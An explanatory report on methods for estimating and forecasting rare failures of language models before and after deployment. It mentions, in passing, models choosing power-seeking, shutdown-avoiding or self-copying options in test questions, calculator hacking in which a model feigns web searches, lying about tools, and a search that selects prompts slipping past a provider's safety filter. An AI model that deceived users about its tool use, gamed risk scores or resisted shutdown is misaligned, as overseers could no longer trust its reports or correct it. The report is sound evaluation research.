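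The study covered 319 events on two models that are tiny by current standards: GPT-2 Small, with about 120 million parameters, and a version of Gemma-2, with about 2.6 billion. For tokens with probabilities between 10^-8 and 10^-7 in 50-token texts from GPT-2 Small, Iterative Unalignment needed about 1,100 samples to come within a factor of ten of the true value 95% of the time, while plain sampling needed about 92 million. Training the copy adds a large fixed amount of computing, but the method still used over 800 times less computing than plain sampling for these tokens. It also worked for events as rare as one in a billion. With 128 samples, 95% of its estimates for the rarest GPT-2 events were typically within a factor of 15 of the true value.

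The method's advantage was smaller for more complicated events. When three chosen words had to appear in any order, it reduced computing by at most a factor of 11. For the most common of these combinations, which had a probability of 0.7%, the method used about 150 times as much computing as plain sampling because of the training it required. It also needed about four times as many samples on Gemma-2 as on GPT-2 Small for single tokens of similar rarity. Destroying a database is more like a combination of events than a single word appearing, and developers may struggle to find a training signal that covers every way of doing it.

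The accuracy target was also loose. If an estimate of one in a million is within a factor of ten, the true rate could be anywhere from one in 100,000 to one in ten million. Over a billion uses, that is the difference between 10,000 failures and 100. The target set no limit on how wrong the worst 5% of estimates could be.

### Subset simulation

Subset simulation, which the engineers Au and Beck published in 2001, needs neither an altered model nor access to the parameters. It breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. A flood that reaches six metres must first reach one metre, then two, and so on. If F₁ to F₆ are floods of at least one to six metres, then

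p = P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × … × P(F₆ | F₅)

where P(F₂ | F₁) is the probability that a flood reaches two metres, given that it has reached one. If each of the six factors is 0.1, p is 0.1^6, or one in a million. A tester can estimate each factor from a modest sample.

For an AI model, the procedure could run as follows:

1. Draw 1,000 inputs at random and score the severity of the model's response to each.
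2. Keep the 100 inputs with the most severe responses, and use the mildest of those responses as a threshold.
3. Make small random changes to the 100 inputs, rejecting any change that takes the response below the threshold, until there are 1,000 inputs again. An acceptance rule keeps them in the same proportions as in the original distribution.
4. Raise the threshold and repeat until at least a tenth of the responses count as failures.

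Each round after the first needs 900 new trials, so six rounds take 5,500 in total. If the samples within each round were independent, the final error would be about 23%, and plain sampling would need about 18 million trials to match it. The actual error is larger because inputs descended from the same ancestor tend to resemble each other.

Subset simulation requires a score that rises on the way to failure. The length of an answer is such a score, but "did the agent delete the database?" has only two possible values, so the early rounds have no intermediate scores to select on. Under-coverage can also return if some failures occur among inputs whose neighbours all look harmless. The early rounds will probably discard that whole region, and small changes may never lead back to it. Yang and colleagues found a similar weakness in a method by Dorman and colleagues that moves through possible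 texts by gradual changes. It estimated moderately rare events well but recorded no event with a probability below about one in 100,000, even though it had a larger computing budget than Iterative Unalignment.

Eshra and colleagues adapted subset simulation to language models in a method called RARETRAP. Text can't change by arbitrarily small amounts, so they start with a list of 200 random numbers. They convert the list into a prompt of 40 tokens using the vocabulary of a small separate model. Small changes to the numbers can produce related prompts. The method gives every prompt a definite probability, but the prompts need not make sense or resemble anything users write.

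Eshra and colleagues studied answers of at least 20,000 tokens and answers that consist almost entirely of repetition. These failures waste computing power and are far from catastrophic, but they have natural severity scores. Across ten open-weight models given prompts built from the same small model, the estimated probability of an overlong answer ranged from 0.13% for NVIDIA's Nemotron-3.5-Lightning to 100% for Phi-4-reasoning. RARETRAP only requires sending prompts and reading responses, so they could also test commercial models. They estimated a probability of 1.3% for GPT-5.4 and about one in 3,000 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a high reasoning setting. The Claude estimate took 3,700 queries, with the threshold rising from 878 tokens to 1,719, then 8,118 and then 20,000.

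These figures apply only to the constructed prompts and are not real-world failure rates. They can also change greatly depending on how the prompts are constructed. For another NVIDIA model, the estimate fell from 54.5% to 0.9% when the prompts were drawn from a different model's vocabulary. In the Claude test, the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts but only about 30% in the last round, so the search was partly selecting prompts that could get past the filter.

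Eshra and colleagues compared RARETRAP with plain sampling in four settings, and the average estimates agreed within sampling error. But the lowest estimate in their main results is about 2 in 10,000, which plain sampling could still check with a moderate amount of computation. They make no claim about accuracy for much rarer failures.

### Rare inputs

RARETRAP estimates how often an unusual input will cause a failure. Researchers had earlier studied this problem on much smaller models. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) used models with one, two or four layers that always output the most probable next token. They asked how often a random string of tokens, such as fragments of Python code or Spanish words, would lead the model to output a particular target token.

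They first ran about 4.3 billion random strings through each model to find targets with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5. Each estimation method could then use only 65,536 model calls, so few that plain sampling would almost never find the target.

For importance sampling, Wu and Hilton changed the distribution of inputs but not the model. One version sampled tokens more often if they tended to push the model towards the target, treating each position separately. It worked better on the smaller models. Another version replaced tokens one at a time and could find tokens that mattered only in combination, which made it more effective on the larger models.

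Both versions search for failing inputs, much as a red team does. Wu and Hilton point out that any red-teaming method could be used for this search, provided the tester can calculate how probable each input is under both the method and the original distribution. The tester could then estimate how often successful attacks would happen, instead of only listing them. Human red teams usually can't supply these probabilities, and the distribution of real users' inputs is itself uncertain.

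### Estimating without a failing example

Importance sampling estimates the probability of failure as zero if the tester never finds a failure. Wu and Hilton illustrate this limitation with a model that computes SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles any input into a 256-bit code. Nobody knows a feasible way to find an input that produces a chosen code, so a search would fail. But the codes behave as if they were random, and a tester who knows this can estimate the probability of any particular code as about 2^-256 without finding an input that produces it.

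The Alignment Research Center argues that a similar approach might reveal catastrophic behaviour in AI models. Its researchers imagine a catastrophe that requires 20 internal features of a model to be active at once. If each feature is independently active on one input in 100, the probability that all 20 are active is (1/100)^20, or 10^-40. A tester could calculate this without seeing the catastrophe. However, if the same unusual inputs activate all 20 features, the true probability could be as high as one in 100. The estimate would then be too low by a factor of 10^38, so the approach depends on knowing which features tend to occur together.

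Wu and Hilton tried a simple version of this idea, which they call activation extrapolation. Activations are the numbers a model computes internally on the way to its output. Their main method records the activations for many random inputs and splits each set into two parts, A and B, that are uncorrelated across the inputs. It then pairs every A with every B, as if the two were independent, so 65,536 real inputs can yield 4.3 billion artificial combinations. The estimate is the share of these combinations that would produce the target token.

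Activation extrapolation was more accurate than plain sampling but less accurate than importance sampling. One weakness is that uncorrelated quantities can still be dependent. For example, A and B might become extreme on the same inputs but in unrelated directions, and so be uncorrelated.

The Alignment Research Center reports that its methods did not outperform importance sampling in its experiments. Its researchers have since had more success in a simpler setting. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) presents a method that uses no samples and is substantially more efficient than plain sampling for wide, simple neural networks with random parameters. These networks have not been trained, however. Training gives a model its abilities, and it may also create the dependencies that make independence a poor assumption.

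Parulekar and Liu applied a form of subset simulation to a model's activations. Their method fits a distribution to the activations and draws samples from it. It rates each sample by the gap between the target token's score and the highest score of any other token, then raises the threshold for that gap until the target token scores highest. Activations can change by tiny amounts, so the method avoids the jumps between one text and another. But it may reach activations that no text would produce, and the fitted distribution may be wrong in the tail, where accuracy matters most. Parulekar and Liu traced some of their most severe underestimates to a poor fit there.

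### Underestimates and overestimates

The ranking of these methods depends on how a comparison penalises different errors. If p is the true probability and q the estimate, Wu and Hilton used the penalty

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

Wu and Hilton's penalty is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low, but only 1.4 for one ten times too high. Yang and colleagues count both as errors of one order of magnitude. An estimate of zero would receive an infinite penalty under Wu and Hilton's measure, so they adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. A tester with a real model would not know those probabilities.

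Parulekar and Liu designed a penalty that stays finite when the estimate is zero and lets the user choose how much more heavily to penalize underestimates than overestimates. With roughly equal penalties, their method did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and about tied with Wu and Hilton's activation extrapolation on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, activation extrapolation did best because it tended to overestimate, particularly for the rarest events. Methods that searched for inputs often returned zero for those events.

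A developer deciding whether to release a model could reasonably prefer the method that overestimates the probability of failure, because a false alarm leads to more testing, whereas an estimate of zero for a failure that can happen may lead to a disaster. But the size of the overestimate varies, so the method could still rank the safer of two models as more dangerous.

The "true" probabilities in these comparisons are also uncertain. Parulekar and Liu note that an event with a probability of 10^-9 occurs about four times in 4.3 billion samples, so its estimated probability has a standard error of about 48%.

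### Choosing a method

| Method | Access needed | Events tested | Rarest events checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling with an altered model (Angell and colleagues) | Parameters, a grader and examples of the behaviour | Harmful, flattering or invented answers to a fixed query | About 10^-4 |
| Iterative Unalignment (Yang and colleagues) | Parameters, training and a suitable signal | Chosen words in short texts; profanity | About 10^-9, for single tokens |
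| RARETRAP (Eshra and colleagues) | Prompts and responses, with a severity score | Overlong or repetitive answers to constructed prompts | Four comparisons with plain sampling; main estimates down to 2 × 10^-4 |
| Importance sampling over inputs (Wu and Hilton) | Parameters and known input probabilities | One output token, in tiny models | About 10^-9, often with estimates of zero |
| Activation extrapolation (Wu and Hilton) | Activations and the final layer | One output token, in tiny models | About 10^-9, with a tendency to overestimate |
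| Subset simulation on activations (Parulekar and Liu) | Activations and the final layer | One output token, in tiny models | About 10^-9, with some severe underestimates |

An outside tester who can only send prompts to a commercial model must use plain sampling or a method like RARETRAP, while the developer can use any of the methods. But none of these studies confirmed an estimate for a realistic harmful behaviour much rarer than one in 10,000. They checked estimates at one in a billion on events such as the appearance of a single word, whose probabilities researchers can establish by other means.

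A large developer could narrow this gap for short answers. To measure a one-in-a-million failure to within 10% by plain sampling, it would need about 100 million answers, far fewer than the billions that models produce each day. If an automatic grader wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag about 10,000 harmless answers along with the 100 or so real failures. People could review these by hand, although they would not see any failures the grader missed. The developer could then compare the result with an importance sampling estimate made beforehand.

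This would be much harder for agents. Angell and colleagues describe how to extend their method to conversations by multiplying the weights from each turn and simulating the user's replies, but they have not tested this. If an altered copy makes each token 0.1% more probable than the original does, a run of 10,000 tokens becomes about 22,000 times more probable, so the weights may be very uneven even when the two models are almost identical. Yang and colleagues tested Iterative Unalignment only on texts of up to 50 tokens.

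## Can a small test forecast failures at the scale of deployment?

Importance sampling can estimate how likely a model is to fail on a query the tester already has. A released model also receives queries that nobody tested, and the riskiest of a billion queries is probably much riskier than the riskiest of a thousand. Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tried to forecast this increase from how risk grows within a small test. Their method uses extreme value theory, which describes how the largest values in a sample grow with sample size. Engineers use the same theory to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of river levels.

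### Extreme value theory

Suppose a tester draws n queries independently from one distribution and gives each a risk score. The highest score varies from sample to sample and tends to rise with n. If its distribution settles into a stable form as n grows, after suitable shifting and rescaling, that form must belong to one of three families:

- **Weibull:** the scores have a ceiling, which the maximum approaches ever more slowly.
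- **Gumbel:** each tenfold increase in n adds roughly the same amount to the maximum.
- **Fréchet:** each tenfold increase in n multiplies the maximum by roughly the same factor.

A number called the shape parameter, γ, identifies the family. It is negative for Weibull, zero for Gumbel and positive for Fréchet. According to Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026), in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, the large majority of well-known distributions fit this scheme for some γ. They also give a formula for extrapolating. If one query in n₀ scores above a high threshold u, then the score that one query in n exceeds is about

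Q(n) = u + (σ/γ) × [(n/n₀)^γ − 1]

where σ measures how widely the scores above u are spread. As γ approaches zero, the formula becomes u + σ ln(n/n₀), which is a straight line when plotted against ln n.

The tester has to estimate σ and γ from the k highest scores in the sample. A small k makes the estimates noisy, while a large k includes ordinary scores that may follow a different pattern from the extremes.

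### The straight-line forecast

Jones and colleagues assume that γ is zero. Their method has five steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability, p, of each of m evaluation queries.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). A p of 0.001 becomes −1.93, 0.5 becomes 0.37 and 0.99 becomes 4.60. The scores can take any value, so every forecast converts back into a valid probability.
3. Rank the scores and estimate S, the share of all queries that would score higher than each one. A standard estimate for the i-th highest of m scores is i/(m + 1).
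4. Plot ln S against ψ for the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b. The slope a is negative because higher scores are rarer.
5. Extend the line to S = 1/n, where n is the number of queries expected in deployment.

At that point on the line, the score is Q(n) and ln(1/n) = aQ(n) + b. Since ln(1/n) is −ln n, rearranging gives

Q(n) = −(ln n + b)/a

The published paper has ln n − b in place of ln n + b, which does not follow from the line before it and appears to be a slip. Converting the score back into a probability gives

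−ln p = e^(b/a) × n^(1/a)

Because a is negative, −ln p shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in n.

For example, suppose the worst of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 0.001 and the worst of 1,000 has one of 0.01. The value of −ln p falls from 6.91 to 4.61, a factor of 2/3. Another factor of 2/3 brings it to 3.07 at 10,000 queries, so the forecast for the worst of them is a p of 4.6%. At 100,000 queries it is 13%. (Here a is about −5.68 and b about −15.6. With the printed sign, the forecast at 10,000 queries would be 99%.)

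Jones and colleagues defend the choice of the Gumbel family by analogy with training. The logarithm of a language model's average error tends to fall linearly with the logarithm of the computation used to train it. Drawing more queries and keeping the worst is also a kind of search, so its results might improve in the same way. This analogy makes γ = 0 plausible but does not establish it, and the forecast is very sensitive to γ. The table gives the forecast worst p for three values of γ, each with σ chosen to match the two observations in the example.

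| Queries | γ = −0.2 (Weibull) | γ = 0 (Gumbel) | γ = 0.2 (Fréchet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (observed) | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 (observed) | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 2.8% | 4.6% | 8.9% |
| 100,000 | 4.8% | 13% | 42% |
| 1 million | 6.5% | 26% | 84% |
| 1 billion | 9.0% | 67% | over 99.99% |

In the Weibull column, p never exceeds 10%, however many queries arrive, while in the Fréchet column a billion queries include one that produces the failure practically every time. Ten scores are too few to tell which column is right. When γ is near zero, the usual maximum-likelihood estimate of γ has a standard error of about 1/√k, which is 0.32 for ten scores. Reducing that to 0.1 would take about 100 scores, all far enough into the tail for the theory to apply.

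### Three measures of deployment risk

Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the n deployment queries. Jones and colleagues forecast it by converting Q(n) back into a probability, as in the example.

Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, these are the queries that produce the behaviour more than half the time. To forecast this share, a tester finds the n at which the line reaches the threshold and takes 1/n. In the example, the line reaches 0.5 at about 47 million queries, so the forecast behaviour frequency is about one in 47 million.

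Aggregate risk is the probability that at least one of n queries produces the behaviour when the model answers each query once:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

The chance of at least one failure during deployment can be high even if each query looks safe, because small probabilities add up over many queries. To forecast this chance, Jones and colleagues simulate a deployment by randomly drawing each query's probability of producing a failure. They use the measured values for ordinary queries and the fitted line for queries too rare to appear in the test.

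### How accurate were the forecasts?

For their main experiments, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using a version of Claude that does not refuse requests. They tested two Claude models from 2024 and their base models. They made forecasts from between 100 and 1,000 of the queries and compared the forecasts with the results for up to 90,000 others. Estimating the probability that a model gives any harmful answer would have required a lot of sampling, so they mostly used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, or of a key word within it, which they could compute directly from the model's parameters.

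They compared the straight line fitted to the ten highest scores with a log-normal baseline, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores. The maxima of a normal distribution also belong to the Gumbel family, so the comparison mainly tests whether fitting only the highest scores gives better forecasts than fitting all of them.

The experiments on misaligned choices used 100,000 system prompts (the standing instructions a business gives a model) for settings such as sales and medicine. Under each prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered two-option questions in which one option involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means being off by a factor of ten.

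| Forecast | Straight line | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, harmful sentence | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency, harmful key word | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, harmful sentence | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Worst-query risk, misaligned choice | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Behaviour frequency, misaligned choice | 1.0 | 4.1 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50, but 72% of the worst-query forecasts for the harmful sentence were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. These large misses were on very small probabilities, and the average absolute error was below two percentage points. Larger tests reduced the error. For 10,000 deployment queries, the average fell from 2.15 orders of magnitude with 100 evaluation queries to 1.29 with 1,000.

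The errors for misaligned choices are small partly because the probabilities were often already high. In the cases that matter most to a developer, where no test prompt had made the misaligned option the more likely one, the error rose to 0.19, compared with 0.28 for the baseline. When Jones and colleagues averaged each prompt's results over ten questions, the two methods did about equally well. Answers to two-option questions may also poorly predict what a model does when it acts freely.

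In a smaller experiment, closer to a developer's real problem, Jones and colleagues sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for the key word. Their forecasts for up to 10,000 queries had an average error of 0.17. Assuming that the worst deployment query would be no worse than the worst test query gave an error of 0.47. When p stayed below 0.5 throughout the test but exceeded it in deployment, the forecasts predicted the rise above 0.5 75% of the time.

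Underestimating risk is usually more dangerous than overestimating it. For the harmful sentence, the straight line underestimated the worst-query risk in 34% of cases and the log-normal baseline in 72%. Jones and colleagues write that an unbiased method should underestimate it half the time. But Q(n) is the score that one query in n exceeds, and the worst of n queries exceeds it with probability 1 − (1 − 1/n)^n, or about 63%. Even a perfect forecast of Q(n) would therefore underestimate the worst query in most deployments. The straight line did so in far fewer cases, so the fitted lines were well above the true Q(n).

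Another test used the forecasts to predict whether a fixed red-teaming budget would find a worse query if spent on many queries from a cheap model or fewer from an expensive one. Choosing by forecast was correct 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that won more often. The forecasts again tended to overestimate, and by more the further they extrapolated.

In all these experiments, the deployment was at most three orders of magnitude larger than the test. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion is six orders of magnitude, though Jones and colleagues expect that reaching billions would need only "slightly more extrapolation" on a logarithmic plot. In the example with three values of γ, the forecasts differ by a factor of about three at 10,000 queries, but at a billion they range from 9% to near certainty.

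### Where the line fails

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) tested the method on prompts from real users. The test used 85,601 prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. For all eleven open-weight models tested, forecasts from 44 prompts were typically too low at some deployment sizes. At the size where each model's forecast was least accurate, the true highest probability was between 5 and 246 times the forecast. Choosing the worst size exaggerates the usual error, and 44 prompts is less than half the smallest test that Jones and colleagues used. Still, the errors made the models look safer than they were, and larger models were no more predictable than small ones.

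Schwarzer and Niekum trace the errors to three causes, including chance variation in which queries make the top ten. The usual estimate of S, i/(m + 1), also slightly overstates how common the highest scores typically are, which tends to raise the forecast. This may explain why Jones and colleagues overestimated so often.

Another cause is that the scores may not follow a straight line. The line overshoots if the scores level off towards a ceiling, and falls short if the tail is heavier than the line implies. The direction of the error can change even for a single behaviour. In a separate analysis of offensive first words, with deployments always ten times the size of the test, the average forecast was too low with 1,000 test prompts and too high with 25,000. A developer therefore cannot treat the method's tendency to overestimate as a safety margin.

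The remaining cause is a rare kind of query that happens not to appear in the test. Suppose one query in 10,000 uses a trick that works unusually well. A test of 1,000 queries will probably contain none of these, while a deployment of 100,000 will almost certainly contain several. If the test contains none, its ten highest scores all come from ordinary queries, so they carry no information about the trick even if they lie on a perfectly straight line.

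No forecasting formula can fix this, so Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model. They repeatedly split a large set of queries into a small mock test and a large mock deployment, then train the model to reduce the forecast's error. In a game where a small model had to keep a password secret, this training cut the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60 and made the worst leaks far less likely. In early runs on the toxic prompts, however, the models' replies degenerated, mostly into strings of asterisks. A gentler version of the training kept the replies normal and cut the squared error by a factor of about three.

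Training against a risk score can also make the score less meaningful. A model scored on the first word of its reply could learn to reveal the password later in the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this by sampling 8,064 longer replies from one model before and after training. The model leaked the password in 388 replies before training and in none afterward. Schwarzer and Niekum have tried the method only on models with up to 8 billion parameters.

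### Forecasts for unseen rewordings

The fixed sentences that Jones and colleagues used stand in for the many ways of giving a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues replaced them with importance sampling estimates of the probability of any harmful answer. They took their rewordings of harmful requests, 7,725 in all, put a random 30% in an evaluation set and treated the rest as the deployment. If F is the share of evaluation queries with an elicitation probability no higher than some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds the threshold is

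1 − F^n

Forecasts made this way closely matched the results for the deployment set at several thresholds.

This test was easier than the one Jones and colleagues used. Angell and colleagues did not fit a tail, so if no evaluation query exceeds a threshold, F is 1 and the forecast risk is zero for a deployment of any size. The deployment set was little more than twice as large as the evaluation set. Each request had 25 rewordings, which were divided at random, so almost every request must have had versions in both sets. The result shows that the estimates hold for new wordings of requests already in the evaluation set, but not whether they hold for new requests.

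Angell and colleagues suggest feeding their estimates into the straight-line forecast, and Parulekar and Liu suggest the same for theirs. The estimates would have to be accurate, because extrapolation magnifies errors. In the two-point example, if the worst of 1,000 queries had a p of 0.02 instead of 0.01, the forecast for 100,000 queries would rise from 13% to 29%. With a p of 0.005, the forecast would fall to 4%. Fitting ten points reduces the effect of an error in any one of them, but a dangerous query could drop out of the top ten if its estimate were wrongly close to zero.

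### Checks before relying on a forecast

A developer can first test its forecasting method on queries it has already scored. With 10,000 of them, it can use 1,000 to forecast the worst score among the other 9,000, then check the forecast against the actual worst score. Repeating this with many random splits shows how large the errors typically are and whether the forecasts tend to be too high or too low. If the method fails when forecasting for about ten times as many queries as it was given, there is little reason to trust it for a million times as many, although success at the smaller scale doesn't guarantee success at the larger one.

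The developer can then refit the line to the top 5, 20 and 50 scores. According to Schwarzer and Niekum, extra points should improve the forecast if the tail is straight and may worsen it if the tail is curved. Estimating γ instead of fixing it at zero would give a range of forecasts. If the range runs from 9% to near certainty, the developer needs a larger test.

Neither check can reveal a kind of query that is missing from the data. Reading the ten highest-scoring queries helps a little, because if they are all variations on one trick, the test may have missed others. Red teams can supply more kinds of query, but the developer would have to score these separately and estimate how often each kind occurs.

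The forecast also assumes that deployment queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, but real traffic changes over time. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be almost identical by common statistical measures and still differ by any amount in their worst cases, because a tiny share of very dangerous queries hardly affects the averages. A limit on how much more common high-scoring queries become is more useful than general similarity. If they will be at most ten times as common in deployment as in the test, the developer can forecast for ten times as many queries. In the example, this raises the forecast for 100,000 queries from 13% to 26%.

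Such a limit is hard to justify when users adapt. Jones and colleagues assume that people do not change their queries in response to the model's answers, but an attacker who learns from each refusal and shares what works can make dangerous queries much more common than they were in any test. Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to score queries after release, refitting the line as they arrive and using it to forecast how much longer the deployment can run at low risk. A new kind of attack would still show up in the scores only after people had begun to use it.

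## How well does a rehearsal on real conversations predict behaviour after release?

Forecasts of rare failures work only if the test queries resemble the ones users will send. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI use a method they call deployment simulation, in which an unreleased model answers messages that users sent to its predecessor. They use the replies to estimate how often the new model will misbehave, and the company can check that estimate a few weeks after release.

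### Replaying past conversations

The method has five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it, including the current model's reply.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
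4. Add any new kinds to the list and fix the instructions that an AI grader will use to recognise each kind. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

Using the same graders before and after release stops researchers from adjusting the definition of misbehaviour until the forecast and result agree. But a grader's mistakes then affect both figures. A grader that misses half of a model's lies before release will probably miss half of them afterwards, so the forecast may match the measured result even though the true rate is twice as high.

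The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. It excluded business accounts, API use, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. The graders looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involved harmful content or sensitive conversations, such as hate or encouraging self-harm, and nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a web search.

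The GPT-5.4 forecasts are the strictest test because Williams and colleagues made their forecasts for earlier models in retrospect. They registered a first set for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before the model's release, and replaced it on 20 April after making the simulation more realistic. GPT-5.4 was already in use by then, but nobody on the team looked at the results until the next day.

### Forecasts against results

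The table compares six of the GPT-5.4 forecasts with the rates after release, per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Previous model (GPT-5.2) | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
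| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Williams and colleagues compared how well their simulation and OpenAI's existing tests predict whether a behaviour will become more or less common. The existing tests use prompts that made earlier models misbehave. In the 13 cases where the real rate of a category of harmful content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 12 times (92%) and the existing tests 7 times (54%). Only four of the 13 cases come from the GPT-5.4 forecasts. Three of the existing tests' six misses were for extremism, where the prompts produced no failures from either the old or the new model, so the tests predicted no change.

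The simulation also predicted roughly how common each behaviour would be. Across 60 forecasts for three models, the correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5. A high correlation was easier to achieve because the actual rates ranged from under one to over 300 per 100,000, so a method could score well just by separating common behaviours from rare ones. Correlation also doesn't measure consistent bias, since forecasts that were all exactly ten times too low would still have a correlation of 1.

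A much cheaper method is to assume that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the last one. To compare the two, Williams and colleagues gave each forecast q a penalty based on the number of flagged replies, K, out of N:

−[K ln q + (N − K) ln(1 − q)] / N

A lower penalty means that the forecast made the observed count less surprising. For GPT-5.4, the simulation had a lower penalty than assuming last time's rate in 11 of 20 categories, but its average penalty was slightly higher, so it gave no overall gain (p = 0.66). It came closer to the actual rate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. But choosing those categories favours the simulation, since assuming last time's rate is wrong by at least that factor in all of them. A developer also cannot know in advance which categories will change that much.

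The average penalty also depends mostly on common behaviours. Fabricated facts affected the comparison over 70 times as much as extremism did, even though the simulation's estimate for extremism was less than a third of the actual rate. A method could therefore score well and still be unreliable for the rarest behaviours on the list.

The nine largest errors in the GPT-5.4 forecasts were all underestimates, so a developer who relied on the forecasts would have been surprised mainly by misbehaviour that was more common than expected.

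### Calculator hacking

The worst miss involved calculator hacking, a minor but odd form of cheating in which a model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for information. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, and OpenAI knows of no other significant new form of misalignment in the ChatGPT traffic it studied. Williams and colleagues later ran their audit on a simulated release of GPT-5.1 and found calculator hacking, so OpenAI could have learned of it before the real release. This is encouraging, but it is only one success, and the behaviour was fairly common.

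The forecast for GPT-5.4 was much worse. The simulation predicted that calculator hacking would fall from 11.0 to 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but it rose to 35.2. In a billion replies, that would mean about 352,000 cases instead of the predicted 17,000. The simulation's forecast was too low by a factor of 21, while assuming no change would have been too low by a factor of 3.

To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations after its release. Let F be the forecast, made by running GPT-5.4 on GPT-5.2's conversations. Let S be the rate when GPT-5.4 replays its own conversations in the simulator, and A its actual rate. Then

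F/A = (F/S) × (S/A)

S/A compares the same model on the same kind of traffic, so it measures how far the simulated environment differs from the real product. F/S keeps the model and the environment fixed, so it measures the effect of changed traffic. The two errors can cancel, so the next forecast may not be accurate even if this one was. For example, if the simulator halves the rate of a behaviour and the old conversations double it, the forecast will be exactly right.

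The simulated environment was the main cause of most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. If the environment had been perfect, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main problem was that they generated replies through a different software pipeline from the one ChatGPT uses. They have since corrected this.

Changes in traffic caused smaller errors, partly because the GPT-5 models were similar and people used them in similar ways. Even so, misbehaviour rates often changed more while a model was in use than when the next one replaced it. OpenAI also updated its instructions to the models during these periods, so users did not cause all of this variation. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying only the most recent conversations, but this would help only with gradual changes.

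### Agents and outside testers

Rehearsals are harder for agents because their actions depend on files, websites and other systems that change. Letting an unreleased agent act on live systems could cause the harm that the rehearsal is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model simulate those systems' responses, using about 120,000 records of tasks that OpenAI employees had given the company's coding agent. They gave this model the original record, a copy of the code from the time, examples of past responses and read-only access to some services.

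A separate AI judge then compared real and simulated endings to the same task. The judge mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had little information, and 49.5% of the time when it had all the information, close to the 50% expected from guessing. However, the original record is less helpful when the new agent does something very different from the old one. A disaster could easily begin that way, so realism on typical tasks is limited evidence of realism in the cases that matter most.

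Outside testers lack OpenAI's private conversations, but they can replay public ones. Williams and colleagues tried this with 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. Their predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private conversations. With WildChat, they also correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 64% of the time, which is not much better than chance.

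### The rarest behaviour a rehearsal can reveal

One registered prediction was that real GPT-5.4 traffic would contain no new kind of misalignment above a certain rate. The calculation behind that rate shows why this method cannot rule out rare disasters. Williams and colleagues assumed that they would detect any new behaviour that appeared at least ten times in the sample they audited. They allowed for up to ten new behaviours and wanted at most a 5% chance of missing any of them, which leaves a 0.5% chance of missing each one.

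For a behaviour to have only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times, its expected number of appearances must be about 20. The sample contained about 700,000 conversations, so the detectable rate was

20 / 700,000 ≈ 0.00286%

or one in 35,000. The audit found no new kind of misbehaviour. A behaviour just below the threshold could still occur about 28,000 times in a billion conversations. By the same standard, a rehearsal with 200,000 conversations could rule out only behaviours more common than one in 10,000, while reaching one in a billion would take 20 billion conversations.

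A rehearsal can detect a rarer behaviour if it is already known, because researchers can write a grader for it in advance and do not need ten examples to notice it. OpenAI puts the limit for known behaviours at about one in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a sample of 200,000 messages would contain one case on average, too few for a precise estimate.

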